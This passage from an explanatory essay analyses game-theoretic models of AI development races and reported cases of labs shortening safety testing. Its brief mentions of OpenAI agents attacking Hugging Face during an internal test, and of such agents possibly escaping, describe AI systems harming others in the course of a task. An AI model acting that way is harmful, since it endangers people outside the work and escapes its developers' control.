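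*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*), with a maximum of 1.

Each team would gain by taking fewer precautions if all the teams were safer than this, and by taking more if they were less safe, because winning would then be worth so little.

The number μ measures how much ability matters compared with recklessness. At μ = 1.5, the gap between the strongest and weakest possible teams is one and a half times the advantage a team gets from dropping every precaution. The risk of disaster, 1 − *s*, is then:

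| Teams | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 70% | 40% |

Halving the enmity does as much good as halving the number of teams, because the two appear in the formula only as a product. If ability hardly matters (μ is close to zero), the teams take almost no precautions.

Nobody knows the value of μ or *e* for real labs, so these percentages are not forecasts. The zeros appear because the model assumes a team can achieve complete safety, which no lab can do today. "Enmity" is a slightly misleading name when the teams are companies. A company with no hostility toward its rivals still has a high *e* if it would earn almost nothing after losing, so *e* partly measures how much more first place is worth than second.

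### Racing for a prize with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. When more firms compete, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed.

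The expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for firms once their number passes a critical level, but they race anyway. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she works, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Two firms are deciding whether to race for AGI. The winner gains 10 if there is no catastrophe, and each firm loses 30 if there is one. The chance of a catastrophe is 40% if one firm races and 45% if both do. A firm that stays out while its rival races has an expected loss of 12. If it joins, its expected loss from a catastrophe rises to 13.5, but it also has a 50% chance of winning a prize with an expected value of 5.5, which reduces the loss by 2.75. Its overall expected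 loss is then 10.75, so it joins. Yet even the winner's expected payoff is negative (5.5 − 13.5 = −8), and both firms would be better off if neither raced.

The result depends on the catastrophe hurting both firms. If it hurt only the firm that caused it, a firm would stay out, because it would then lose nothing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in a race to move first, where the loss from failure is part of every player's payoff and so cancels out when a player compares going ahead with holding back.

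The risk of catastrophe cancels out completely only if the player's own decision does not change it. In the example, if joining raised the chance of a catastrophe to 50% instead of 45%, the firm would expect to lose 12.5 and would stay out. "Someone else will build it anyway" is therefore a good reason to race only for a firm that adds little danger by joining. A firm that considers itself more careful than its rivals will easily believe that it adds little danger.

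In the Harris School's account, the model may explain why some AI executives warn about the technology and ask for regulation while spending billions of dollars on it. They could sincerely want everyone to slow down and still lose by slowing down alone. Executives who exaggerate the danger or want rules that burden smaller competitors could behave the same way, so this behaviour is weak evidence for the model.

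### How much of the haste comes from the contest?

Labs in these models hurry because they want the prize and because they ignore some of the harm their haste does to others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to measure how much each reason contributes.

Gan models three labs during a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Safety research continues throughout, so a slower lab knows more about controlling its models when it reaches each level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three.

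The labs also compete for a commercial prize worth half the industry's total value. A lab that arrives a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning it, compared with one in three if all three labs are evenly matched.

Gan compared this race with a rule under which all the labs spend the same share on research, a share chosen to maximise their joint profits.

| Three labs | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
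|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The large difference comes from how much safety a lab demands in return for waiting. Let *V* be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total hazard, which is the sum of the monthly risks. A racing lab accepts the delay only if

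*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's figures, the right side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. Under the common rule it is only *r*, or 0.25%, because a delay that applies to every lab does not change who wins.

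How much the contest explains depends on which of the two causes Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that the common rule would achieve. Gan also tried removing the other cause first, by making each lab count all the harm that its own research does to the industry. That lowered the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 33%, leaving 39% of the improvement for the contest to explain.

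The order in which Gan removes the two causes matters because they reinforce each other. A lab that counts only a third of the harm it does gives the prize three times as much weight relative to the danger. Removing either cause also removes their joint effect, so that effect is counted toward whichever cause Gan removes first. Averaging the two orders is a reasonable compromise, but the average depends heavily on how dangerous a full-speed takeoff is.

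| Contest's share of the improvement | If full speed carries a 75% risk | If full speed carries a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

On average, the contest explains more of the race than the ignored harm does in the more dangerous scenario, and less in the other. Its share shrinks as the assumed risk falls further. When Gan removed the contest first, its share was 35% at a full-speed risk of 15%, and zero at about 12%. At that point, the labs' impatience and their disregard for each other's losses are enough to produce the whole race.

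All these results depend on scenario values, which Gan says are not estimates. The 18 months, the 75% risk and the three labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore assumes, rather than predicts, that labs will race through takeoff in 18 months, and calculates what would happen if their incentives changed.

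The 69-month figure also calls for caution. Under the common rule, the labs almost stop research, and progress continues mainly because their computing power doubles every six months regardless. After 69 months they would have roughly 2,900 times their starting amount. Labs might not buy chips at that rate if they were using so few of them for research. The common rule also considers only the labs' own profits, so a rule that also counted everyone else's losses might be even stricter.

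In Gan's model, every lab devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety work, so the race does not reduce that share. But the labs reach dangerous capabilities before the safety work has had time to produce results. When Gan raised the safety share to 25% for all the labs, the chance of catastrophe in the race fell only to 54%, because the labs responded by also spending more on capability research.

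### More rivals and bigger prizes

In most of the models, more competitors make a race more dangerous, though for different reasons. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues keep the industry's total resources fixed, so with more firms, each has less and devotes more of it to speed. In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own computing power. Two racing labs use 11% of theirs for research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. With four labs, the share rises to 95%, the highest the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81%.

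Those figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given speed stays the same however many labs share it. If each additional lab adds its own hazard, each lab may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in every case that Gan calculated. Similarly, in Loury's patent-race model, each firm puts in less effort as more firms join, but their combined effort rises.

Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win a crowded race. At *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, their formula gives a 3% risk with two teams and 1.3% with five. At lower values of μ, where ability matters less, extra teams make the race more dangerous.

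Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that giving firms more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, more resources can make AGI safer, because each firm can put more into both speed and safety. Above it, more resources can make AGI less safe.

In Gan's model, a larger prize makes the race much more dangerous. If the prize is a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, racing labs cut the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to 8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. If the prize is three-quarters, they raise that share to the limit of 95%. Making the prize depend half as strongly on arriving early has nearly the same effect as halving it. A valuable market therefore need not cause a dangerous race if customers can easily switch to a better model that arrives later.

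### When rivals hold back

In the models so far, labs make one choice and keep to it. Real labs can watch each other and respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) showed in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that this can be enough to make two selfish firms slow down without a government forcing them.

Each of the two firms in the model chooses at every moment how fast to advance its capability, from a complete pause to a maximum speed. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. The level of capability that safety researchers and institutions can handle, called the safety threshold, rises steadily but more slowly than the firms' maximum speed. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the leading firm goes above it, a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

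Suppose, with invented figures, that a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profits by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%. Suppose also that the threshold rises at half the maximum speed and that the firms discount future profits by 30% a year. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow by 10% a year. If both keep pace with the threshold, profits grow by only 5%, but there is no danger. The firms do better by pacing together if the risk above the threshold is more than 5% a year.

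A firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens faces a harder choice. By slowing to the threshold's speed, it gives up 10 percentage points of growth and its rival gives up nothing, so it slows down only if the risk is more than 10% a year. In general, if *g* is the threshold's speed as a fraction of the maximum, α is the growth that a firm gains from its own full-speed progress and β is what it loses from its rival's, the two cutoffs are

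(1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α.

Below the lower cutoff, the firms cannot keep pacing together, because either would gain by breaking away. Above the upper cutoff, they will not race forever, because a leader would rather slow down for a while, even alone. Between the cutoffs, both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects. Firms in this range can sustain pacing by each threatening to race forever if the other breaks away. The threat works only if each firm can see what the other is doing, so hidden progress weakens it.

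Both cutoffs fall when safety research advances faster, which makes pacing easier. The firms must also start close enough to the threshold. In the example, with a risk of 9% a year, two equally advanced firms that have gone too far will pause if safety research needs up to about 15 months to catch up. If it needs longer, they never stop racing, because their existing systems would remain dangerous during the pause while their profits didn't grow.

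Profit-seeking firms may also tolerate a risk that the public would not. In the example, a 4% annual risk of disaster is too low to make the firms slow down, yet it adds up to about a one-in-three chance over a decade. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as the harm from a disaster, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the losses to society.

Gan is more pessimistic about voluntary restraint. If one lab alone adopts the common rule's speed, its two rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35% of computing power, and risk falls 27% as much as it would under the rule. A pledge by all three would fail because each would gain by breaking it. In Gan's model, though, each lab picks one research share for the whole takeoff, so none can punish a rival that breaks the pledge. Gan's disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh is largely about whether labs could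 detect cheating and respond before the cheater gained a decisive lead.

A firm may also hold back to let someone else discover whether the technology is safe. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) modelled two firms that can each launch a product immediately or test it privately and launch later. An immediate launch reveals for certain whether the product is safe. If it is not, the firm withdraws it and pays for part of the harm. If it is safe, the firm keeps more than half the market when its rival launches.

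Suppose two firms each have a product with a 55% chance of being unsafe, the liability equals one period's profit from a safe product, and private testing is perfect. Launching immediately loses money on average, so the firms would do best if both waited. If the two products' risks are moderately correlated, the outcome depends on how much of the market an early launcher keeps. At 90%, each firm launches immediately whatever the other does. At 60%, both wait. At 70%, each launches early only if it expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by the fear of missing out.

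When private tests are unreliable and the two products are very similar, a firm can learn more by watching its rival's launch. Each may then wait for the other to go first, even when launching early would raise their joint profits. As the chance that the products are unsafe rises, the firms shift from rushing towards waiting, and eventually neither would launch early even if they cooperated. Choi and colleagues find that the public is usually better off without early launches if the possible harm is very large.

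Their model suits faults that a company can fix by withdrawing its product, but not a catastrophe that would destroy both companies, because nobody would be left to learn from the first launch. In the model, a failed launch even benefits the other company, which may get the whole market.

### Do races for patents or credit fit these models?

The predictions of these models depend mostly on three of the original argument's premises: a large prize for being first, a trade-off between speed and safety, and harm that falls partly on others. A race for intellectual property may meet the first premise, but it usually doesn't meet the other two.

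A patent race has a large first prize. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, a loser that gets nothing has an *e* of 1. Scientific credit is divided more evenly. Hill and Stein found that scooped structural biologists received 21% fewer citations, which corresponds roughly to an *e* of 0.2, although scientists expected 59% fewer, or an *e* of about 0.6.

The formula needs a change before it can describe such races, because a scientist whose rival publishes a faulty result does not suffer a disaster. If a failure hurts only the team responsible, and every losing team gets 1 − *e* whatever happens to the winner, the same steps give

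*s* = 1 − *e* + μ/*n*, again with a maximum of 1.

With five teams and μ = 1.5, the teams take every precaution if *e* is 0.2, but accept a 30% chance of failure if *e* is 0.6. Scientists' exaggerated fear of losing could therefore be enough to make them careless. At *e* = 1, as in a patent race, the chance of failure is 70%. This is the same as when everyone shares the disaster, because a team that loses has nothing left to protect. But the failure here is a wrong paper or a worthless patent, which usually harms its author or owner most.

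The trade-off between speed and safety is also weaker for patents than for releases, because a developer can file a patent first and test afterwards. None of these models includes that option.

A race to release a model, or to develop a better one in secret, can meet all three assumptions, but even then the models support different versions of the argument about safety work. Only the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues include developers' choice of how careful to be. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms cannot affect the progress of safety research. In Gan's, labs spend a fixed share on it, and Choi and colleagues leave investment in safety for future work. These three models are about developers who move too soon, which a lab could do without ever cutting its safety budget.

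A race for credit is more like the race in the models when the research itself involves running a dangerous system. If the agents that OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes had escaped, they could have harmed people who had no part in the race.

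## Does openness calm the race or feed it?

Labs in a race act on what they believe about each other. A false rumour about a rival's result led OpenAI to set thousands of agents to work on the Navier–Stokes equations. Better information might help, but its effect depends on whether a lab discloses how capable its models are, how its methods work, or how to make models safe.

### Revealing how capable a model is

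In the 2013 race model, teams that know more about capabilities usually take more risks. The previous section covered teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues also modelled teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. The table gives the risk of disaster with two teams. As before, *e* is enmity and μ measures how much ability matters compared with recklessness.

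| | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, μ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

In the top row, teams that know nothing about either team's capability both choose a safety level of 0.75. A team that knows its own capability chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. Capability cannot exceed 1.5, so the strongest possible team chooses 0.75 and every other team chooses less. A weak team risks little by choosing a low safety level, because it is unlikely to win and its choice can cause a disaster only if it does. The stronger team wins, and its capability averages 1.0, so its safety level averages 0.5.

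When both teams know both capabilities, the leader needs to consider only the gap between them. The weaker team will cut its precautions until a risky win is worth no more to it than a safe loss. At *e* = 1 a loss is worth nothing, so the weaker team would give up every precaution to win, and the leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is no larger than its lead. That lead averages 0.5, but the risk is slightly above 50% because safety is complete at 1 and any lead beyond that doesn't reduce the risk further.

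At *e* = 0.5 the weaker team gives up sooner, so the leader can set its safety level at twice its lead. This is why revealing both capabilities lowers the risk in the middle row. When capability matters more, revealing both again becomes riskier than letting each team know only its own. If each team knows only its own capability, a disaster can happen only when both teams are fairly weak, which quickly becomes rare as μ rises. With both capabilities public, it can happen whenever the teams are close, which remains more common. For two teams at *e* = 0.5, this switch happens at a μ of about 1.67. At *e* = 1, revealing both is never the safer of these two options.

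These results are a weak argument for hiding capabilities from rivals. Most of the increase in the top row comes from teams learning about themselves, which labs already do whenever they test a model. Also telling the rival adds two points in the top row and subtracts three in the middle row. Secrecy has a clear advantage only in the bottom row, and Armstrong and colleagues warned that it can also prevent teams from building enough trust to reach an agreement.

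Fudenberg and Koh modeled two firms that hold back because each threatens to race if the other does. They found that this restraint weakens when firms can hide their capabilities. They added a delay between developing an AI system internally and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead. Its rival will eventually notice and start racing too, but will not catch up.

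How much delay the firms' restraint can survive depends on the danger. With the invented figures from the previous section, and a constant risk whenever capability is above the safety threshold, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives these limits:

| Annual risk of disaster above the threshold | Longest delay at which both firms hold back |
|---|---|
| 5% or less | None |
| 6% | 10½ months |
| 7% | 2 years |
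| 9% | 6 years |
| 10% or more | Any delay |

The two models disagree mainly because they treat time differently. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once and cannot react to what the others do. They learn about ability, which they cannot change, and use the information to decide how much risk to take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm keeps watching the other and learns whether it is still holding back. Disclosure is therefore most useful to labs that are trying to restrain each other over a long period, and more dangerous near the end of a race that someone is about to win permanently.

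Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a hidden model brings neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys it. The assumption about danger is too optimistic, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The assumption about profit is also doubtful. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that companies have a growing incentive to use their best models for their own research instead of selling rivals the same tools. If hidden models speed up research, a secret lead could grow faster than in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

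A lab could reveal its progress without releasing anything by letting outside evaluators work inside it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of frontier models. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes METR's limited access when she led its assessment of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Each question needed an obvious connection to the risk of misaligned models, so METR could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. The companies could redact what they had shared, and for months only a small group within METR could see and discuss all of it. Such an assessment can inform the public, but it would be a slow way for one lab to learn that another had sped up.

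### Publishing how it works

When a lab publishes its methods, it gives away part of its lead. Gan considers an ideal case in which every lab publishes its capability findings at once, so a discovery by one lab advances all of them equally. No lab can get ahead, so working faster no longer improves its chance of winning the commercial prize.

Publication also changes how Gan's three labs weigh the danger. A lab that works in private gets the full benefit of its extra speed but counts only a third of the added hazard to the industry. When the labs share their work, the same extra effort moves everyone forward by only a third as much, so each lab weighs a third of the benefit against a third of the harm. The industry would strike the same balance if it acted as one company, so the labs slow to the pace of Gan's common rule without having to agree on a speed.

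Gan calls this a benchmark and lists three ways in which real publication falls short of it:

- Labs publish late. With Gan's figures, a lab six months ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 44% chance of winning the prize instead of 33%, so an embargo as long as DeepMind's could bring back much of the contest.
- Labs can publish most of their work and keep the best of it private, which again gives them a reason to hurry.
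- Foreign labs can read the findings without publishing their own, a possibility that Gan leaves out of the model.

Transparency also has to be enforced, because if the other labs publish everything, a lab that secretly holds something back has a lead that nobody else can see.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) worried about incomplete openness. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and more of them will be near the front when someone is about to build a superintelligent system. Bostrom imagined that making such a system safe might take six months of work that nobody could do until the system was otherwise finished. A developer with a long lead could pause for that work, but one with rivals close behind would lose the lead to someone less careful if it paused. The same applies to precautions that make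 a system slower or weaker. More competitors also make it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

Bostrom also thought openness might calm a race. Developers who expect to share in the benefits of AI even if they lose have less reason to put speed before safety. A lasting commitment to openness could give them that expectation, but a lab has not made that commitment if it reserves the right to stop publishing later. He thought publishing early was less harmful than publishing late, because ideas published early would probably have spread anyway by the time the race became dangerous.

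Gan and Bostrom disagree about whether the decisive last step would be public. In Gan's ideal case it would be, so developers would gain nothing by taking it quickly. Bostrom expected developers to start the final stretch from nearly the same place and still compete to finish it.

In the 2013 model, when every team knows everyone's capability, the risk depends only on the number of teams and on μ, the range of possible capabilities, divided by *e*, which measures how bad it is for a team to lose. Openness then makes the race safer only if it reduces *e* by a larger proportion than μ. Suppose two teams start with *e* = 1 and μ = 1.5, and sharing methods halves μ to 0.75. The risk rises from 52% to 75%. If sharing also halves *e*, because the loser can still use much of what the winner has found, the risk returns to 52%.

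AI methods spread without anyone's permission. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives the example of o1, the "reasoning" model that OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI revealed little about how it worked, but the release showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. So a lab can reveal something about its methods just by showing what its model can do. Companies also train their models on the outputs of rivals' models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has reported distillation campaigns by three Chinese labs that involved more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

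Arbel and Tokson conclude that racing ahead of China gains little, because a leader's progress also helps its followers advance. That gives a government good reason to doubt that it can win a permanent lead, but it is less reassuring about companies. When a company's advances take a few months to leak, it still gets a head start worth having, and its followers stay close enough to frighten it. This is more like the close race that Bostrom feared than the shared frontier in Gan's model.

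*Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, comes closer to Gan's ideal. It proposes that the United States and China jointly regulate frontier AI and let each other see all AI research. As Cotra describes it, anyone could see nearly everything an AI researcher can see, including training code, and could run the same experiments. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would stay secure. The plan would address both private research and foreign rivals. The two countries could also agree to ban whatever they found too dangerous, so the plan would not rely on openness alone to slow anyone down. Cotra likes the idea but doubts it will happen, because companies would have to give up extremely valuable intellectual property and the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China.

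### Keeping safety research private

Bostrom thought that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", as long as it did not reveal too much about other things. But labs leave some of their safety research unpublished. *On closed-door AI safety research* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, introduced the term "safety hoarding" for withholding such work to gain a commercial advantage.

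The post collects differing accounts from people who have worked at the labs. Calvin French-Owen, formerly of OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said OpenAI publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk. Both may be right, because French-Owen was mainly describing work on practical problems such as abuse and political bias. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he met resistance when he tried to publish research that drew attention to existential risk. Two Anthropic researchers described more freedom to publish, but said the company does not publish everything and that writing papers takes time from other work.

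These accounts are good evidence that labs hold back safety research, but much weaker evidence about why. A lab might hope to attract business customers as the only safe choice, or to be ready before its competitors when regulation tightens. It might also have found a safeguard that works but costs too much, and want to keep critics from asking why it isn't used. But the post attributes most unpublished work to ordinary causes, such as lack of time or results that seem too minor for a paper.

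Labs also have good reasons to withhold some findings. A detailed account of how to defeat a released model's safeguards would help attackers. Some safety research also makes models more capable. A reader commenting on *On closed-door AI safety research* gave the example of scalable oversight, which aims to let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot easily check themselves. Publishing it could give every lab both better supervision and a stronger model. The post's author suggested that a trusted intermediary might decide which details were safe to share.

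Hoarding is clearer in the self-driving car industry. In interviews published in 2025, Sandhaus and colleagues found that people in the industry regarded safety knowledge as a private competitive advantage. Their companies have to show that a car is safe before they can sell it widely, so whoever solves a safety problem first can reach the market first. AI labs mostly do not face such a requirement. If governments imposed one, labs would have more reason both to do safety research and to keep the results to themselves.

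Withholding a safety technique can hurt the lab that withholds it, since a rival's accident may harm everyone. In the 2013 model, making a rival ten percentage points safer raises a team's expected payoff by 0.1 × (1 − *e*) if that rival wins. The gain is 0.05 at *e* = 0.5. At *e* = 1, a team loses everything by coming second, so it gains nothing from making the winner more careful. A larger gap between first and second prize therefore gives labs less reason to share safety findings.

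Outside researchers also lose when labs keep safety work private, because they have to guess which problems the labs have already solved. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects, partly on safety grounds, to a system in which the best scientists can reach the frontier only by joining one of a few secretive companies. Outsiders might be especially useful for safety research because, as Bostrom argued, developers find out quickly if they have overestimated what their system can do, but can go on wrongly believing that it is safe for much longer.

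Sharing safety findings would probably reduce the danger by less than one might expect, because the labs would respond by racing faster. Gan calculated the effect of getting 25% more knowledge from every month of safety research. If the labs' speed stayed the same, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because they would speed up, as they do when they all spend more on safety, it would fall only to 66%, a reduction about a quarter smaller.

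Felstead argues that competition law may also discourage sharing. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint safety evaluation in 2025, but it focused on models they had already released. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggested they may have feared that working together on unreleased models would draw closer attention from regulators. By September 2026 the labs were more willing to cooperate openly. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI was working on safety measures with both competitors. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies hoped to launch their own standards body by early 2027. A common standard would not by itself oblige them to share unpublished research.

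### Credit rewards disclosure as well as haste

The desire to be first pushes scientists to hurry, but it also pushes them to disclose, since nobody gets credit for a secret discovery. Patents encourage disclosure too. A company that profits from a secret method or an early release has an incentive to keep its work secret. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* links corporate labs' retreat from open science to fierce competition and the advantage of moving first in the market.

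Bostrom noted that AI researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because papers build their reputations, which gives companies a selfish reason to be open. If publishing first earned less credit, that reason would weaken, while the commercial reasons for secrecy would remain. The change would probably not slow frontier labs much, because they compete mainly over products and private technical leads.

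In the stopping model described earlier, a researcher with no rival worked about eight months longer than one who faced the highest risk of being scooped. Her paper was much better, but nobody else could use or check the work in the meantime. That delay might be welcome for a method that makes models more dangerous, but for a safety technique it could mean that other labs release models without it during those eight months.

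The effect on openness depends largely on how journals and employers reduce the reward for priority. If they simply gave less credit for publishing, researchers would have less reason to disclose anything. If they instead gave more of the credit to the runner-up, as in Hill and Stein's model, researchers would still have to publish to receive it. Even then, they would have less reason to hurry, so results would stay private for longer.

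## Have AI labs cut safety work to keep up with rivals?

AI labs have shortened safety tests, published safety reports late and loosened written promises while rivals were catching up. It is harder to show that competition was the reason, because a lab may have several reasons to hurry and seldom tells outsiders which mattered most.

### Google after ChatGPT

Google declared its "code red" in late 2022 because it feared that ChatGPT would damage its search business, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. In January 2023 the New York Times described an internal presentation about the company's response, which included a plan to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI products. A fast-track procedure called the Green Lane would push fairness and ethics reviewers to approve products sooner.

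Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6 and opened it to the public in March. In April, Bloomberg reported that an employee who tried Bard before the launch had called it a "pathological liar", and that the head of Google's AI governance team had overruled colleagues who thought it was not ready. The team's head replied that she had added to their list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who chose to launch Bard as a limited experiment. Whoever made the decision, the presentation is strong evidence that competition was a motive, because Google planned faster reviews as part of its response to a rival. Much of the early harm was to Google itself. Bard made a mistake about a space telescope in its first advertisement, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

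Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025, without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and the tests it has run. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek had all released major models since January, and Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company was launching models faster to keep up with the industry. She also said that Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish the card once the model was past its experimental stage. Google published a short card about three weeks after the model's release.

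Google gave a competitive reason for launching quickly and a different reason for the missing model card. The episode doesn't show that Google skipped a test. But people used the model for three weeks before outsiders could read even a brief account of the testing, which was too late for any warning from them to affect the launch.

### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations and interpret images, on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July the Washington Post reported that some of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic dangers, such as an ability to teach people to build biological weapons or to help hackers develop new cyberattacks. In the Sun Journal's version of the story, three people, speaking anonymously for fear of retaliation, said that the team had to meet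 a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*.

OpenAI had also invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. The invitation shows that the company's leaders expected the model to pass, which is a bad sign in people about to judge test results. It doesn't show that they would have ignored a failure.

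OpenAI partly confirmed the story. Barrett Media's *OpenAI Employees Believe Company Rushed Safety Protocol on GPT4-Omni* (2024) reports that a representative of the team responsible for the tests told the Post that the tests had taken a single week, which was enough time to complete them. According to Windows Central, a spokesperson admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff but denied that OpenAI had cut corners. The two sides may agree on the facts, because a team can run every planned test in a week and still have no time to repeat a strange result or try harder to draw out a hidden ability.

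OpenAI published its full safety report on GPT-4o in August, almost three months after the launch. It rated the overall risk as medium, which was low enough for release under the company's rules. If that rating was right, OpenAI did not release a model in its hurry that it should have held back. But the rating depended on the tests that staff had complained about.

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, resigned the week of the launch. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his complaint that safety had been losing out to products for years. This supports the safety staff's general account, though Leike was describing a long decline, not that week of testing.

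### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. Its sources were eight OpenAI staff and outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). They said that testing took six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, but that some testers had less than a week for o3, then about to be released. One current tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) and many other reports repeated the story, but they all relied on the same eight people.

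According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. TechBriefly also mentions DeepSeek, whose reasoning model had appeared in January. OpenAI instead said automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

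Automation could account for much of the change. If a test has 1,000 questions and a person needs ten minutes to put each one to the model and mark the answer, the test takes one person about four weeks. Software can do it in an afternoon. Using GPT-4's six months as the starting point also exaggerates the fall, because OpenAI described that time as "iteratively aligning" the model, which included improving its behaviour as well as testing it.

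OpenAI did not run some tests at all, and automation is a poor explanation for that. The company had committed to testing whether someone could make a model more dangerous by training it further, for example on material about biological weapons. Such tests need special data and outside experts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on the newer o3-mini gave a result of this kind for GPT-4o but none for later models. The company replied that no standard procedure required the extra training, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods.

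Some dangers also take time to find, however fast the software is. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the testing. Experienced testers might find the same abilities sooner in a later model because they would know where to look, but they would not have that advantage with an ability that no earlier model had.

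The evaluation organisation METR wrote that it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and only with simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as expecting that more effort would have produced better performance, so METR may have underestimated what o3 could do.

OpenAI (2025) stated in its safety report on o3 that METR's work had taken 15 days and used earlier versions of the model. A former employee told the Financial Times that testing unfinished versions was bad practice, while OpenAI said they were nearly identical to the final ones. OpenAI did not avoid outside scrutiny of o3, since two other research groups and government institutes in the United States and Britain also had early access.

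The few published figures do not form a steady trend.

| Model | Release | What is known about testing time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Six months, including work to improve its behaviour |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | One week for the tests of catastrophic risk |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR received a version one week before release |
| o3 | April 2025 | 15 days for METR, less than a week for some others |

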